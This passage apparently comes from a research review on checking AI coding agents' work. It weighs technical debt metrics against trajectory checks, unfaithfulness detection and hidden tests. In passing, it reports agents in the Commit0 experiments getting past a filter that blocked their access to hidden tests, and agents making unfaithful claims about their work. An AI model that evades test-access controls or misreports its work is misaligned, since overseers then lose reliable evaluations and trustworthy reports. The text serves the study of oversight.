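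Of the signals in the table, parallel implementations look most like the remains of an abandoned attempt. But they are also common when nothing has failed, as the rewrites in about half of Ma and colleagues' series of requests show. An overseer could reduce false alarms by checking when the second version appeared and whether anything uses it, which again requires the history.

In CodeThread, changes to error handling were associated with later failure. Someone has to judge each change against the intended behaviour, so this signal is most useful for choosing which lines to read.

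Trajectory checks are far more selective than the assumed debt flag when the records exist. FaithDetector flagged 87% of unfaithful claims and about 2% of faithful ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is unfaithful by almost 40. The assumed debt flag multiplies the odds by 2.

Hidden tests check the behaviour itself. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running one of their hidden checks costs about a tenth of a cent in computing, not counting the work of writing the tests. Agents must also be unable to see the tests. In the Commit0 experiments, some agents got past a filter meant to block their access to the tests and finished libraries, and the researchers had to exclude those runs.

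Even good tests cover only what their writers foresaw. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 changes to open-source projects that each introduced a defect and were followed by a change that fixed it. The median time between the two changes was 88 days. In one case, a contributor changed how the testing tool Pytest recognised virtual environments, which are separate sets of installed packages. The new method relied on a marker file that environments made with the conda package manager lacked, and users found the problem about three weeks later.

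The researchers gave agents the original tasks and also tested the results for the later defects. On average, 11 models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without the defect. When the researchers told the models about the defect, the success rate was 91.2%. A human developer had made such a mistake in every task, so these figures do not apply to ordinary work. They do show that a solution can pass every test for the request and still contain a serious fault. A debt metric would probably miss most of these faults. In 129 of the 212 cases, the test for the defect failed because the program gave a wrong result rather than crashing.

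### When a debt metric is worth checking

The best argument for debt metrics is that they take very little computation. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, the messages took up about 1% of the text that the models processed, and the complexity tool reread only the files that had changed. Coverage reports took much longer to produce on SlopCodeBench, where rerunning the agents' tests took at least a third as long as the model's own work. A complexity or duplication score can be computed without the trajectory, hidden tests or knowledge of what the user asked for. An overseer can therefore compute it for a codebase that changed hands months ago, and repeat the calculation each week to see whether the code is becoming harder to change.

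A weak signal can also help someone who has already decided to read only part of the code. With such a signal, the reviewers in Kamei and colleagues' study would have found 35% of the risky changes instead of 20% for the same amount of reading. That is an improvement even if some of the flagged changes are not faulty.

The main argument against these metrics is that the overseer might make better use of the time. In the earlier calculation, checking 312 flags uncovered 24 failed requests and missed 16. At ten minutes a flag, the checking would take 52 hours, or more than two hours for each failure found. In two hours, the overseer might instead test the most important feature or carefully compare one report with its trajectory.

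A good score can also do harm if someone takes it as a reason to skip reading the trajectory or running tests. When the trajectory or suitable tests are available, a debt metric is better used to decide which code to check first. Someone who inherits only the finished repository has fewer options, but debt can still show them what to test. For example, a second parser that nothing calls is a good reason to run the program on the input that parser was meant to handle.
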